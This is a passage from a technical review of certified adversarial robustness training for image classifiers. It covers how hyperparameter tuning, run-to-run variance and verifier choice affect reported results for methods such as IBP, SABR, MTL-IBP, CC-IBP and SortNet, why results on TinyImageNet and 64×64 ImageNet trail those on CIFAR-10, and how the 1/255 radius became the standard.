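The bias seems small when a group tunes only one number. De Palma and colleagues set aside a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images, trained CC-IBP on the rest with five values of α, and chose the value with the lowest sum of ordinary loss and estimated worst-case loss on the held-out images. At both radii, this gave the same α as tuning on the test images. After retraining on all the training images, certified accuracy was 63.70% instead of 63.78% at 2/255, and 35.11% instead of 35.27% at 8/255. However, the other settings came from the original tuning.

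A wider search leaves more room for bias, and Kaulen and colleagues tuned 14 settings for MTL-IBP and similar numbers for other methods. They repeated the whole search on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the training images as a validation set. The best trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy were worse than those from tuning on the test images, for every method at 2/255 and nearly always at 8/255. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance. If the final networks did not use the full training set, having fewer training images would explain part of the gap. Kaulen and colleagues did not run this check on TinyImageNet.

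### How large a gap has to be

Even without tuning, a certified accuracy is an estimate from a limited number of images. For a network that certifies 26% of 10,000 images, the standard error is

√(0.26 · 0.74 / 10,000) = 0.0044, or 0.44 percentage points.

The 95% confidence interval is about ±0.86 points. A certified accuracy of 13% on the 50,000 evaluation images of 64×64 ImageNet has a standard error of only 0.15 points.

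Part of this error cancels when two networks are tested on the same images, because they tend to fail on the same ones. *CTBENCH* reports that six CIFAR-10 networks, trained with different methods at 2/255, all certify 4,311 of the 10,000 test images, and that none certifies 2,350. If their failures were independent, the counts would be about 507 and 35. The standard error of the difference between two networks depends on how many images only one of them certifies. With 1,000 such images, it is about √1,000 / 10,000, or 0.32 points. For two networks near 26% certified accuracy with independent failures, it would be 0.62 points.

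Results also vary between training runs, because the random seed affects the starting weights, the order of the images and other details. *CTBENCH* includes three TinyImageNet runs per method, and the standard deviation of certified accuracy ranges from 0.19 points for IBP to 0.42 for CROWN-IBP. Two runs of the same method would differ by a full point in about one in 2,500 pairs if the standard deviation were 0.2, and in about one in eleven if it were 0.42. A one-point gap between single runs is therefore fairly good evidence of a real difference for most of these methods, but weak evidence for CROWN-IBP. A gap of 0.3 points means little for any of them. These estimates are rough, because a standard deviation calculated from three runs is imprecise.

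According to *CTBENCH*, earlier papers ran each experiment with three seeds and reported the best result. On average, the best of three runs is 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, or 0.16 to 0.36 points here. However, Mao and colleagues trained TAPS and STAPS only once on TinyImageNet, so those results cannot be the best of three.

### SABR with a much smaller box

De Palma and colleagues introduced three losses that all beat SABR's published certified accuracy on TinyImageNet by more than five points. They then tuned SABR themselves, using the same settings as for CC-IBP. This reduced the relative box size λ from 0.4 to 0.01 and raised the ℓ1 regularization weight fifty-fold, from 0.000001 to 0.00005. ℓ1 regularization adds a small multiple of the sum of the absolute weights to the loss. It is generally used to reduce overfitting, but it also tends to narrow interval bounds, because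 a linear layer with weights W turns an interval of half-width r into one of half-width |W|r.

After retuning, SABR's clean accuracy rose from 28.85% to 38.68% and its certified accuracy from 20.46% to 25.85%. MTL-IBP's lead over SABR in certified accuracy shrank from 5.63 percentage points to 0.24, well within the variation between training runs. De Palma and colleagues attribute the earlier SABR results to insufficient tuning and too little regularization.

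Larger networks had helped far less than retuning did. When Mao and colleagues doubled the width of CNN-7 in their paper on tightness, certified accuracy rose from 19.46% to 19.92% for IBP and from 21.21% to 21.36% for SABR.

De Palma and colleagues reached 20.33% clean and 12.39% certified accuracy with SABR on 64×64 ImageNet, which the original SABR experiments did not cover. In the same experiments, certified accuracy was slightly lower for CC-IBP (11.87%) and MTL-IBP (12.13%). Only Exp-IBP was clearly higher, at 13.30%, and the minimum of 0.05 for α favoured Exp-IBP.

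### The same code for every method

*CTBENCH* uses one code base for six certified training methods. On TinyImageNet, it trains CNN-7 with each method for 160 epochs, and ε is still rising for about half of them. It verifies every network with IBP and CROWN-IBP first, then uses MN-BaB for the remaining images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

The code also corrects a problem with batch normalization. In some earlier programs, the averages changed between running the attack and computing the loss, so the attack targeted a slightly different network from the one being trained. The new code computes the averages once per batch and uses them throughout. This also makes it possible to add an ordinary loss on unaltered images, and the weight of that loss became another setting to tune.

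These are the published and rerun results for TinyImageNet at 1/255, in per cent. The last column gives the mean and standard deviation over three runs.

| Method | Clean, published | Clean, rerun | Certified, published | Certified, rerun | Certified, three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 25.92 | 26.77 | 17.87 | 19.82 | 19.87 ± 0.19 |
| CROWN-IBP | 25.62 | 28.44 | 17.93 | 22.14 | 21.69 ± 0.42 |
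| SABR | 28.85 | 30.58 | 20.46 | 20.96 | 21.14 ± 0.20 |
| TAPS | 28.34 | 28.64 | 20.82 | 21.58 | 21.54 ± 0.22 |
| STAPS | 28.98 | 30.63 | 22.16 | 22.31 | 22.03 ± 0.25 |
| MTL-IBP | 37.56 | 35.97 | 26.09 | 27.73 | 27.49 ± 0.21 |

CROWN-IBP gains the most, 4.21 points, and moves ahead of SABR and TAPS. Part of this gain probably comes from the stronger verifier, MN-BaB, which certified 2.25 points more than CROWN-IBP bounds did on the CROWN-IBP network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. For IBP on TinyImageNet, 0.78 points of the 1.95-point gain come from ℓ1 regularization, since the same training without it gave 19.04%.

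Most of the published order in the middle of the table disappears when results are averaged over three runs. CROWN-IBP, TAPS and STAPS are within half a point of one another, too close to rank from three runs each. STAPS's lead over SABR shrinks from 1.70 points in the published results to 0.89 in these averages, but MTL-IBP's lead over STAPS grows from 3.93 to 5.46 points.

*CTBENCH* used the same code for every method but did not tune them all equally thoroughly. It tried three values of α for MTL-IBP. For SABR, it started from the published λ of 0.4 and tried only increasing it, even though De Palma and colleagues had already shown that a much smaller box works far better. SABR's λ stayed at 0.4, and its certified accuracy in *CTBENCH* is almost five points below the 25.85% they reported.

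The choice of verifier is unlikely to explain this gap. De Palma and colleagues used OVAL instead of MN-BaB, but on a CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 the two verifiers gave different results on only 15 of 10,000 images. Most of MTL-IBP's lead over SABR in the table therefore comes from the value of λ. STAPS was also run with its published λ, 0.6, so its result may be too low for the same reason.

### Searching for the best trade-offs

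The two MTL-IBP results in the table also show a problem with comparing single networks. The rerun network has higher certified accuracy but lower clean accuracy than the published one, so neither is better on both measures. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compare the methods by their whole Pareto fronts. For each method, they search as follows:

1. Train networks with ten random combinations of settings. Measure their clean accuracy and the certified accuracy that IBP, CROWN-IBP and CROWN can prove.
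2. Fit a statistical model that predicts both accuracies for untried combinations, along with the uncertainty of each prediction.
3. Choose the combination that the model expects to improve the front most, train a network with it, and update the model. Repeat until there are 100 networks.
4. Run the whole search twice more with different random seeds and merge the three fronts.
5. Verify the networks on the merged front with α,β-CROWN, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image. If some have nearly identical results, verify only one of them.

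In step 3, improvement means growth in the area under the front. This area contains every pair of accuracies that at least one network matches or exceeds. The ranges for the settings were deliberately wide, and the search did not start from published values.

The experiments included TinyImageNet, with IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP. The table shows the two ends of each front, in per cent:

| Method | Clean, most accurate network | Certified, same network | Clean, most certified network | Certified, same network |
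|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 34.24 | 20.79 | 31.92 | 21.82 |
| CROWN-IBP | 32.38 | 20.71 | 30.82 | 22.20 |
| SABR | 42.27 | 23.13 | 40.61 | 28.86 |
| MTL-IBP | 39.80 | 30.45 | 39.75 | 30.67 |

The 30.67% network, rather than its neighbour on the front with 30.45%, has the highest certified accuracy on TinyImageNet in these experiments.

All four methods had been undertuned. IBP improved mainly in clean accuracy, which rose from 26.77% in *CTBENCH* to 31.92%, while certified accuracy rose by two points. By the end of training, the retuned IBP network's loss gave a weight of about 87% to the ordinary loss on unaltered images and 13% to the loss from the interval bounds. Recent work had dropped this mixture and trained IBP on the bounds alone. With the mixed loss, IBP nearly matches the published STAPS network in certified accuracy and is almost three points better in clean accuracy, without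 using any attacks.

Better tuning helped the older methods, but the gap between methods that train with attacks and those that don't remained. MTL-IBP's best certified accuracy is 8.47 points above CROWN-IBP's, compared with 8.16 points in the published results. On this dataset, tuning helped SABR much more than the older methods, and SABR's lead over CROWN-IBP grew from 2.53 to 6.66 points.

SABR's results from four papers show how much its settings matter:

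| TinyImageNet results | λ | Clean (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues | 0.4 | 28.85 | 20.46 |
| *CTBENCH* | 0.4 | 30.58 | 20.96 |
| De Palma and colleagues | 0.01 | 38.68 | 25.85 |
| Kaulen and colleagues | 0.002 | 40.61 | 28.86 |

For the last network, Kaulen and colleagues changed not only the box size but also the training radius, which they increased by a factor of 1.8, and the attack radius, which they increased by a factor of 2.7. But the 8.40-point spread within one method is larger than the published gap between any two neighbouring methods in the ranking.

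Even this search may not have found the best settings, because values smaller than it allowed might work better. The MTL-IBP networks on the front use an α of about 0.001, the lowest value allowed, and the best λ for SABR was close to the same limit.

### SABR against MTL-IBP

Kaulen and colleagues conclude that SABR is better for high clean accuracy and MTL-IBP for high certified accuracy. The evidence for this on TinyImageNet is limited because MTL-IBP's front consists of only two almost identical networks, which don't show how many images an MTL-IBP network with 42% clean accuracy could certify.

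The search may also have disadvantaged SABR. It ranked networks by what the faster verifiers could prove, and for the seven SABR networks on the front, this ranking agreed only loosely with the one from complete verification (a rank correlation of 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement). The search could therefore have rejected SABR networks that α,β-CROWN would have ranked higher. SABR's front was also still improving late in the search. Its area grew by 7.0% between the 50th and 75th trials of each run and by another 2.0% by the 100th, compared with 0.4% and 0.6% for MTL-IBP.

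The search trained each combination of settings only once, so luck in training also affects the results. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the networks from the CIFAR-10 fronts at 2/255 with three seeds, some were worse on average than others on both measures. They therefore treat differences from earlier results of up to 0.5 points as insignificant. MTL-IBP's 1.81-point lead over SABR in certified accuracy is larger than that, but a longer search or a better ranking method could still shrink it. The search did not include TAPS or STAPS, so it is unknown whether they would also gain from much smaller boxes or larger attack regions.

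### What the original authors could afford

These reruns do not suggest that the original figures were wrong. With the published IBP settings for MNIST at ε = 0.3, the *CTBENCH* code gave 93.18% certified accuracy, close to the published 93.10%. Further tuning raised it to 93.80%. Kaulen and colleagues also retrained CIFAR-10 networks with published settings in their own code and obtained similar results. The original studies had explored only a small part of the possible settings.

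A larger search would have taken a lot of compute. One STAPS run on TinyImageNet took about 92 hours in the *CTBENCH* experiments, so 300 runs would take about three years on one card of the same type. De Palma and colleagues tuned α and the ℓ1 weight by hand, first finding the right order of magnitude and then the leading digit. The search by Kaulen and colleagues took 1,577 hours for MTL-IBP and 1,495 for SABR on H100 cards, which are much faster than those used for the original experiments.

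The better settings also make verification slower. Each SABR network on the TinyImageNet front took about 127 hours to verify, whereas MN-BaB verified the original SABR network in about two hours. The verifiers and hardware differ, but a small λ also produces networks with looser bounds, so branch and bound takes longer. A group with limited compute for verification had good reason to prefer a larger box.

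On 64×64 ImageNet, De Palma and colleagues needed about 98 hours to train one MTL-IBP network, more than five times as long as on TinyImageNet. At that ratio, a search like the one by Kaulen and colleagues would take almost a year on one H100 for MTL-IBP alone, not counting complete verification. Neither their study nor *CTBENCH* included this dataset.

As a result, the baselines on 64×64 ImageNet have had less scrutiny. The 6.13% for IBP dates from 2018, before the improvements by Shi and colleagues. On TinyImageNet, better tuning and verification raised IBP's certified accuracy from 17.87% to 21.82% without changing how it computes bounds. With current settings, IBP would probably also exceed 6.13% on 64×64 ImageNet, so the rise to 13.30% with Exp-IBP likely overstates the newer loss's contribution.

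## How far the results trail CIFAR-10

De Palma and colleagues trained CNN-7 with CC-IBP on all three datasets, which makes the method good for comparing them. Certified accuracy was 63.78% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, but only 26.39% on TinyImageNet and 11.87% on 64×64 ImageNet, both at ε = 1/255.

De Palma later trained CC-IBP six times in each setting, with a smaller α on the two larger datasets, and also ran AutoAttack on every network. His averages, in per cent, are the better basis for a comparison:

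| CC-IBP, average of six runs | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 64×64 ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 79.83 | 54.13 | 41.31 | 26.41 |
| Accuracy under AutoAttack | 69.03 | 36.06 | 30.00 | 16.75 |
| Certified accuracy | 63.51 | 34.89 | 26.45 | 13.56 |

The larger datasets have the smaller radius, so the gaps would be wider at an equal radius.

### Four ways to measure the gap

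The size of the gap, and even the order of the datasets, depends on the measure:

| Measure | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 64×64 ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy, points behind CIFAR-10 at 2/255 | 0 | 28.6 | 37.1 | 50.0 |
| Share of correctly classified images that are certified | 79.6% | 64.5% | 64.0% | 51.3% |
| Certified accuracy as a multiple of a constant classifier's | 6.4 | 3.5 | 53 | 136 |
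| Clean accuracy as a share of an adversarially trained network's | 90.5% | 69.3% | 87.6% | 65.5% |

The difference in percentage points matters most to someone who wants to use the classifier. Out of 100 images, the CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 gives a correct and guaranteed answer for about 64, and the 64×64 ImageNet network for about 14. But this difference doesn't separate the difficulty of classification from the difficulty of certification.

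Measured by the share of correctly classified images that are certified, TinyImageNet at 1/255 is level with CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In the original experiments, CC-IBP's share was about 80% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 66% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 68% on TinyImageNet and 61% on 64×64 ImageNet, where Exp-IBP's was 59%. A higher share doesn't always mean a better network, since a constant classifier would score 100%. When CC-IBP was retuned and rerun on 64×64 ImageNet, its share fell to 51%, although clean accuracy rose by 6.79 points and certified accuracy by 1.69, because most of the additional images it classified correctly were hard to certify.

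Dividing certified accuracy by the constant classifier's accuracy puts 64×64 ImageNet far ahead. This ratio helps show that a network with 13.56% certified accuracy has learned a great deal about the images, but it is a poor way to compare datasets because its maximum is 10 on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on 64×64 ImageNet. A fairer way to allow for guessing is to measure how much of the gap between the constant classifier's accuracy and 100% a network closes. Networks close 59% and 28% of the gap on CIFAR-10 at the two radii, 26% on TinyImageNet and 13% on 64×64 ImageNet.

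The last measure shows how much clean accuracy is lost with certified training. The table uses De Palma's adversarially trained teachers as the reference because they have the same architecture in all four settings, although a CNN-7 with ordinary training would be the more natural choice. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy too, so the shares in the table are somewhat too high. The error is largest at 8/255, where the teacher classifies only 78.16% of the unaltered images correctly. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, a CNN-7 trained only on unaltered CIFAR-10 images reached 89.89%. Compared with that network, CC-IBP at 8/255 keeps 60% of the clean accuracy instead of 69%.

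### Lost accuracy and failed certification

Every test image belongs to one of four groups, which add up to 100% in each column:

| Share of test images (%) | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 64×64 ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified without any change | 20.17 | 45.87 | 58.69 | 73.59 |
| Classified correctly, but AutoAttack succeeds | 10.80 | 18.07 | 11.31 | 9.66 |
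| AutoAttack fails, but there is no proof | 5.52 | 1.17 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| Certified | 63.51 | 34.89 | 26.45 | 13.56 |

Lower clean accuracy accounts for the whole gap in certified accuracy, measured in percentage points. At 2/255, TinyImageNet is 37.06 points behind CIFAR-10, and its share of misclassified images is 38.52 points higher. Its share of correctly classified images that an attack succeeds on is 0.51 points higher, and its share that is neither successfully attacked nor proven robust is 1.97 points lower. On 64×64 ImageNet, the gap is 49.95 points and the share of misclassified images is 53.42 points higher.

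Most of this gap in clean accuracy is already present in the adversarially trained teachers, which misclassify 11.77% of clean images on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 52.82% on TinyImageNet and 59.70% on 64×64 ImageNet. CC-IBP adds 8.40 points to the error on CIFAR-10, 5.87 on TinyImageNet and 13.89 on 64×64 ImageNet. Certified training reduces clean accuracy less on TinyImageNet than on CIFAR-10, and 5.49 points more on 64×64 ImageNet.

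Counting in percentage points understates the problem of certification, however, because a misclassified image can't also count as a failed proof. Among correctly classified images, AutoAttack succeeds on 14% for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 27% for TinyImageNet and 37% for 64×64 ImageNet. Another 7%, 9% and 12%, respectively, withstand the attack but are not proven robust.

The CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 certify 2.40 times as large a share of the images as the TinyImageNet networks. This factor is the product of the ratio in clean accuracy (1.93) and the ratio in the share of correctly classified images that are certified (1.24). For 64×64 ImageNet, the same two ratios are 3.02 and 1.55, and their product is 4.68. On a logarithmic scale, where factors add up, clean accuracy accounts for about three quarters of the gap on both datasets and failed certification for the rest.

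Most of that last quarter comes from successful attacks, which no verifier can fix. Missing proofs account for only about 5% of the total gap on TinyImageNet and 8% on 64×64 ImageNet.

### Progress since 2020

The larger datasets have gained more than CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The 2020 figures in the next table come from CROWN-IBP networks, and the 2024 figures are the best that De Palma and colleagues obtained with their three losses. The 2026 figures come from AD-CERT on CIFAR-10, the MTL-IBP network that Kaulen and colleagues retuned on TinyImageNet, and De Palma's CC-Dist networks on 64×64 ImageNet. All are certified accuracies of ReLU networks, in per cent:

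| Dataset and radius | 2020 | 2024 | 2026 | Gain since 2020, in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 33.38 | 35.44 | 35.84 | 2.46 | 7% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 15.86 | 26.39 | 30.67 | 14.81 | 93% |
| 64×64 ImageNet, 1/255 | 8.73 | 13.30 | 14.12 | 5.39 | 62% |

In 2020, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 2.1 times as high as on TinyImageNet and 3.8 times as high as on 64×64 ImageNet. By 2026, these ratios had fallen to 1.2 and 2.5. Progress on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 was slow. COLT certified 60.5% in 2020, and AD-CERT reached 65.08%, a relative gain of 8%.

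Part of the progress comes from stronger verifiers. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the 2020 networks' accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack is 35.69% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 20.52% on TinyImageNet and 10.26% on 64×64 ImageNet. No verifier could have certified more than that for these networks. Better networks must therefore account for at least 10.15 points of the gain on TinyImageNet and 3.86 points on 64×64 ImageNet, but only 0.15 points on CIFAR-10. Training probably contributed more than this minimum on CIFAR-10, since a verifier rarely certifies every image that survives an attack.

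Better tuning also explains a large part of the gain on TinyImageNet. Kaulen and colleagues reached 22.20% with CROWN-IBP, so 6.34 of the 14.81 points required no new kind of loss. However, their networks also had a better initialization and a stronger verifier than the 2020 networks.

The newer losses gain most from a small α and a strong verifier, but the best α for CC-IBP at 8/255 is still as high as 0.5. This is consistent with the slow progress at that radius. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations in this setting.

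### SortNet: a network that cannot enlarge a change

The limitation is specific to these networks. SortNet, a different architecture that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2022, certifies 40.39% of the CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. De Palma's CC-IBP networks could not reach that level with any verifier, because their accuracy under AutoAttack averages 36.06%.

A SortNet neuron computes its output in four steps:

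1. Add a learned constant to each input.
2. Take the absolute value of each result.
3. Sort these values from largest to smallest.
4. Multiply the sorted values by fixed weights and add them up. The weight of the i-th largest value is (1 − ρ)ρ^(i−1), where ρ is at least 0 and below 1.

These weights never add up to more than 1. With ρ = 0.5, for example, they are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on.

If no input to the neuron changes by more than ε, its output can't either, which makes the neuron 1-Lipschitz for the ℓ∞ distance. Adding a constant doesn't affect the size of a change, and taking the absolute value can't increase it. If every value changes by at most ε, so does each value in the sorted list. The final sum is at most a weighted average, so it also changes by at most ε. Stacking such neurons preserves the property, however many layers the network has.

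With inputs of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.3, added constants of zero and ρ = 0.5, the sorted absolute values are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the output is 0.25 + 0.075 + 0.025 = 0.35. If each input can change by up to 0.1, the output is largest at 0.6, −0.3 and 0.4, where it rises by 0.0875 to 0.4375. The output of an ordinary neuron that added the inputs could change by 0.3.

Because no class score can move by more than ε, the lead of the true class over any other class can shrink by at most 2ε. The network is therefore provably robust at an image if it classifies the image correctly with a lead of more than 2ε, which is about 0.063 for ε = 8/255. Checking this takes one ordinary pass through the network, and certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes about eight seconds on one graphics card.

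#### Why the neurons sort

A simpler way to build a 1-Lipschitz network is to use ordinary neurons and require the absolute values of each neuron's weights to add up to at most 1. Zhang and colleagues prove that such networks can't represent some very simple rules robustly. Suppose an image has d pixels, each black or white, and the task is to detect whether any pixel is white. The largest pixel value is 0 for an all-black image and 1 for every other image, so a classifier that uses this value can tolerate changes of up to 1/2 per pixel. The average pixel value changes by only 1/d when one pixel turns white. For this and many related rules, Zhang and colleagues construct datasets on which no network of the simpler kind, whatever its size, is certifiably robust beyond a radius of 1/(2d).

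Sorting lets the neuron use every value by rank, from the largest to the smallest. When ρ = 0, it uses only the largest, which makes it the same as the neuron in an earlier architecture, the ℓ∞-distance net.

Sorting thousands of values in every neuron would make training very slow, so Zhang and colleagues randomly drop values during training instead. Each value is independently kept with probability 1 − ρ and otherwise set to zero, and the neuron outputs the largest result. In the example, the output is 0.5 with probability 0.5, 0.3 with probability 0.25, 0.2 with probability 0.125 and 0 otherwise. The average is 0.35, the same value that sorting gives. On 64×64 ImageNet, one epoch took 715 seconds with the smaller SortNet, compared with 16,269 seconds with the 2020 CROWN-IBP network.

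### Do CIFAR-10 rankings carry over?

At first, SortNet also led on the larger datasets. Its 18.18% on TinyImageNet and 9.54% on 64×64 ImageNet were higher than the best earlier figures in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, 17.64% and 8.73%, which both came from ReLU networks. These leads of 0.54 and 0.81 points were much smaller than SortNet's lead of 5.42 points over the best earlier ReLU network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Newer ReLU methods have since overtaken SortNet on both of the larger datasets:

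| Setting | SortNet, clean (%) | SortNet, certified (%) | CC-IBP, clean (%) | CC-IBP, certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.72 | 56.94 | 79.83 | 63.51 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.84 | 40.39 | 54.13 | 34.89 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 25.69 | 18.18 | 41.31 | 26.45 |
| 64×64 ImageNet, 1/255 | 14.79 | 9.54 | 26.41 | 13.56 |

On CIFAR-10, SortNet leads CC-IBP at 8/255 but trails it at 2/255. The classes and training images are the same at both radii, so a smaller radius is enough to reverse the ranking without a larger dataset. When the radius falls from 8/255 to 2/255, CC-IBP's clean accuracy rises by 25.70 points and SortNet's by only 12.88. SortNet keeps its strict limit on every neuron at any radius, while CC-IBP can reduce the weight of the interval bounds.

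SortNet's main weakness on the larger datasets is that it classifies far fewer images correctly than CC-IBP. Of the images it does classify correctly, it certifies 71% on TinyImageNet and 65% on 64×64 ImageNet, compared with 64% and 51% for CC-IBP. A stronger verifier would not be enough for SortNet to catch up, because certified accuracy cannot exceed accuracy under PGD, which for SortNet is only 21.57% on TinyImageNet and 11.93% on 64×64 ImageNet.

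De Palma and colleagues list eight methods with results on TinyImageNet and on CIFAR-10 at both radii. The rank correlation with TinyImageNet is 0.76 for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 0.29 at 8/255. This difference is due entirely to SortNet, and without it both correlations are 0.68. The correlations are rough, because several neighbouring methods differ by less than the variation between training runs. CIFAR-10 results give a reasonable indication of the ranking of similar ReLU methods on TinyImageNet, but a method with a very different architecture can lead on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and lose that lead on TinyImageNet.

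### Classes, training images and network size

TinyImageNet and 64×64 ImageNet have more classes and fewer training images per class than CIFAR-10. Either difference could lower certified accuracy, and so could a network too small for the task. Only the effect of network size has been tested directly, and only over a limited range.

More classes make robustness harder to achieve, because the true class must stay ahead of 999 others on 64×64 ImageNet, instead of nine on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues blame the number of classes for the failure of a newer training strategy for ℓ∞-distance nets on TinyImageNet. The strategy raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 33.30% to 40.06%, but reached only 11.04% on TinyImageNet, compared with 16.31% for the older strategy. However, the network trained with the older strategy also had a small ReLU network on top, and TinyImageNet differs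 from CIFAR-10 in more than the number of classes. Training the same network on 10, 100 and 1,000 classes of 64×64 ImageNet, with the same number of images per class, would better isolate the effect of the number of classes.

Comparing the two larger datasets gives some indirect evidence. They have the same image size and radius, and 64×64 ImageNet has about two and a half times as many training images per class as TinyImageNet. Yet the certified accuracy of De Palma's CC-IBP networks is only about half as high on 64×64 ImageNet. A shortage of images per class can't explain that difference, so the number of classes, or the finer distinctions between them, is a more likely cause.

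The number of images may still contribute to the gap between TinyImageNet and CIFAR-10, which has ten times as many per class. De Palma and colleagues used an ℓ1 regularization weight of 0.00005 on TinyImageNet, about seventeen times the 0.000003 they used on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Because ℓ1 regularization reduces overfitting, the larger weight suggests that overfitting was a bigger problem on TinyImageNet, but this is weak evidence because the regularization also narrows the interval bounds. They also cite a 2024 study in which additional generated images improved 1-Lipschitz networks, but they did not use such images in their own experiments. Adding them to CC-IBP or MTL-IBP training on TinyImageNet would test the explanation directly.

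Moderately larger networks have helped little. On these datasets, SortNet has five sorting layers, each 5,120 neurons wide, followed by a small ReLU network that Zhang and colleagues certify with interval bounds. A larger version raised certified accuracy from 17.92% to 18.18% on TinyImageNet and from 9.02% to 9.54% on 64×64 ImageNet. It took about four times as long to train on TinyImageNet and three times as long on 64×64 ImageNet. Doubling the width of CNN-7 on TinyImageNet had similarly small effects for IBP and SABR.

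These experiments don't rule out a benefit from much larger networks, and Zhang and colleagues expect further gains from size. But CNN-7 is already large enough to recognise many more images than its certified versions do, as De Palma's adversarially trained teachers show. For SortNet, the type of layer may matter more than the size. All its layers are fully connected, so it lacks the convolutions that help ordinary networks recognise the same pattern anywhere in an image. Zhang and colleagues leave a convolutional version to future work.

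## What a radius of 1/255 leaves out

A certificate at ε = 1/255 covers every image that differs from the original by at most one 8-bit step in each colour value. A stored value of 128 can become 127 or 129, and the other values can change independently at the same time. For images stored with 8 bits per value, this is the smallest useful radius, because a smaller one would allow no change.

Many harmless changes fall outside a radius of 1/255, which lets each value move by at most one step. Brightening an image by 1% of the scale moves every value by 2.55 steps. Changing one value by two steps also exceeds the limit, even if the other 12,287 stay the same. A certificate at 1/255 gives no information about either case.

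### How 1/255 became the standard

The choice goes back to the 2018 experiment in which Gowal and colleagues produced the first certified result on 64×64 ImageNet. They trained a residual network with 1.8 million hidden neurons in three ways and tested it at 1/255:

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.16 | 0.00 | none |
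| Adversarial | 48.48 | 29.97 | not reported |
| IBP | 15.96 | 9.12 | 6.13 |

The ordinary network classified about half of the unaltered images correctly, and PGD found a harmful change for every one of them. Changing each colour value by at most one step was therefore enough to make the test demanding. The network was too large for a complete solver, so the 6.13% comes from interval bounds alone. Gowal and colleagues acknowledged that their results looked poor beside the clean accuracy of larger ordinary networks, but stressed that nobody had formally shown robustness on ImageNet before, even to changes as small as 1/255.

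Xu and colleagues used the same radius in 2020 for 64×64 ImageNet and TinyImageNet. In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021), Shi, Wang and colleagues gave prior work as their reason for using 1/255 on TinyImageNet. By then, any new method needed a figure at 1/255 to be comparable with published results. Comparability is a good reason to keep a benchmark, but it is unrelated to how much a classifier's inputs will change in use. Researchers who test only with attacks often choose larger radii, such as the 4/255 in a result on full-size ImageNet that De Palma and colleagues cite.

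### Comparison with the CIFAR-10 radii

The usual CIFAR-10 radii are 2/255 and 8/255, so 1/255 looks like an easier test. But a 64×64 image has four times as many values to change as a 32×32 one. One way to take this into account is to compute the Euclidean length of the largest permitted change. If all d values move by ε, the length is

√(d · ε²) = ε√d.

| Image size | Values d | Radius ε | Largest Euclidean length |
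|---|---|---|---|
| 64×64 | 12,288 | 1/255 | 0.435 |
| 32×32 | 3,072 | 2/255 | 0.435 |
| 32×32 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.74 |

The first two lengths are exactly equal, because doubling the side of the image doubles √d and this cancels the halving of ε. A 64×64 image would need a radius of 4/255 to match the length of 1.74. The 2018 experiment was slightly easier by this measure, since Gowal and colleagues tested on central crops of 56×56 pixels, for which the length is 0.380.

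If a class score changes by at most 1 per unit of Euclidean distance, changing each colour value of a 64×64 image by up to 1/255 can move the score by at most ε√d = 0.435. Many scores move much less. A linear score with weights wᵢ moves by at most ε · Σ|wᵢ|. When the squared weights sum to 1, this bound is 0.435 if all the weights are the same size, but only 0.004 if all the weight is on a single colour value. The effect of a perturbation therefore depends on the network as well as on ε√d.

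Two tests that allow changes of equal length can also differ in difficulty, because the distances between images grow with resolution too. For example, enlarging every 32×32 image to 64×64 by copying each pixel into a 2×2 block doubles the Euclidean distance between any two images, so a change of length 0.435 becomes half as large relative to that distance.

The extra pixels need not make certification any harder. A classifier for 32×32 images can be applied to the 64×64 versions by adding a first layer that averages each 2×2 block. If no colour value changes by more than ε, no average changes by more than ε, so every image that is robust at radius ε in the small version is robust at the same ε in the large one. For the same pictures, 1/255 at 64×64 is therefore no harder than 1/255 at 32×32, which is no harder than 2/255 at 32×32.

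By this reasoning, TinyImageNet and 64×64 ImageNet have an easier radius but a harder classification task. This comparison is incomplete because real 64×64 photographs contain detail that enlarged ones lack, and distinguishing 200 or 1,000 classes may depend on that detail. Still, the fact that the two lengths are equal is not evidence that certified accuracies at 1/255 and 2/255 measure the same degree of robustness.

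### Why small radii suit strong verifiers

A larger radius makes verification harder mainly because more ReLUs can switch between on and off. In the earlier example, the scores a = ReLU(x) + 0.1 and b = ReLU(x) come from two separate neurons. If the image has x = 0.15 and x can change by 0.1, both ReLUs stay on, and CROWN finds the exact margin of 0.1. If x can change by 0.4, it ranges from −0.25 to 0.55, and both ReLUs can be on or off. The best straight-line bounds then give a lower limit of about −0.07 on the margin, so CROWN can't prove that a stays above b, and the verifier has to split the range at zero.

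Mao and colleagues estimate that about 1% of ReLUs can switch in the networks and at the radii usually studied. On a 64×64 image, 1% of CNN-7's ReLUs would be about 8,200. Branch and bound can succeed only if it settles most images after splitting a small fraction of these.

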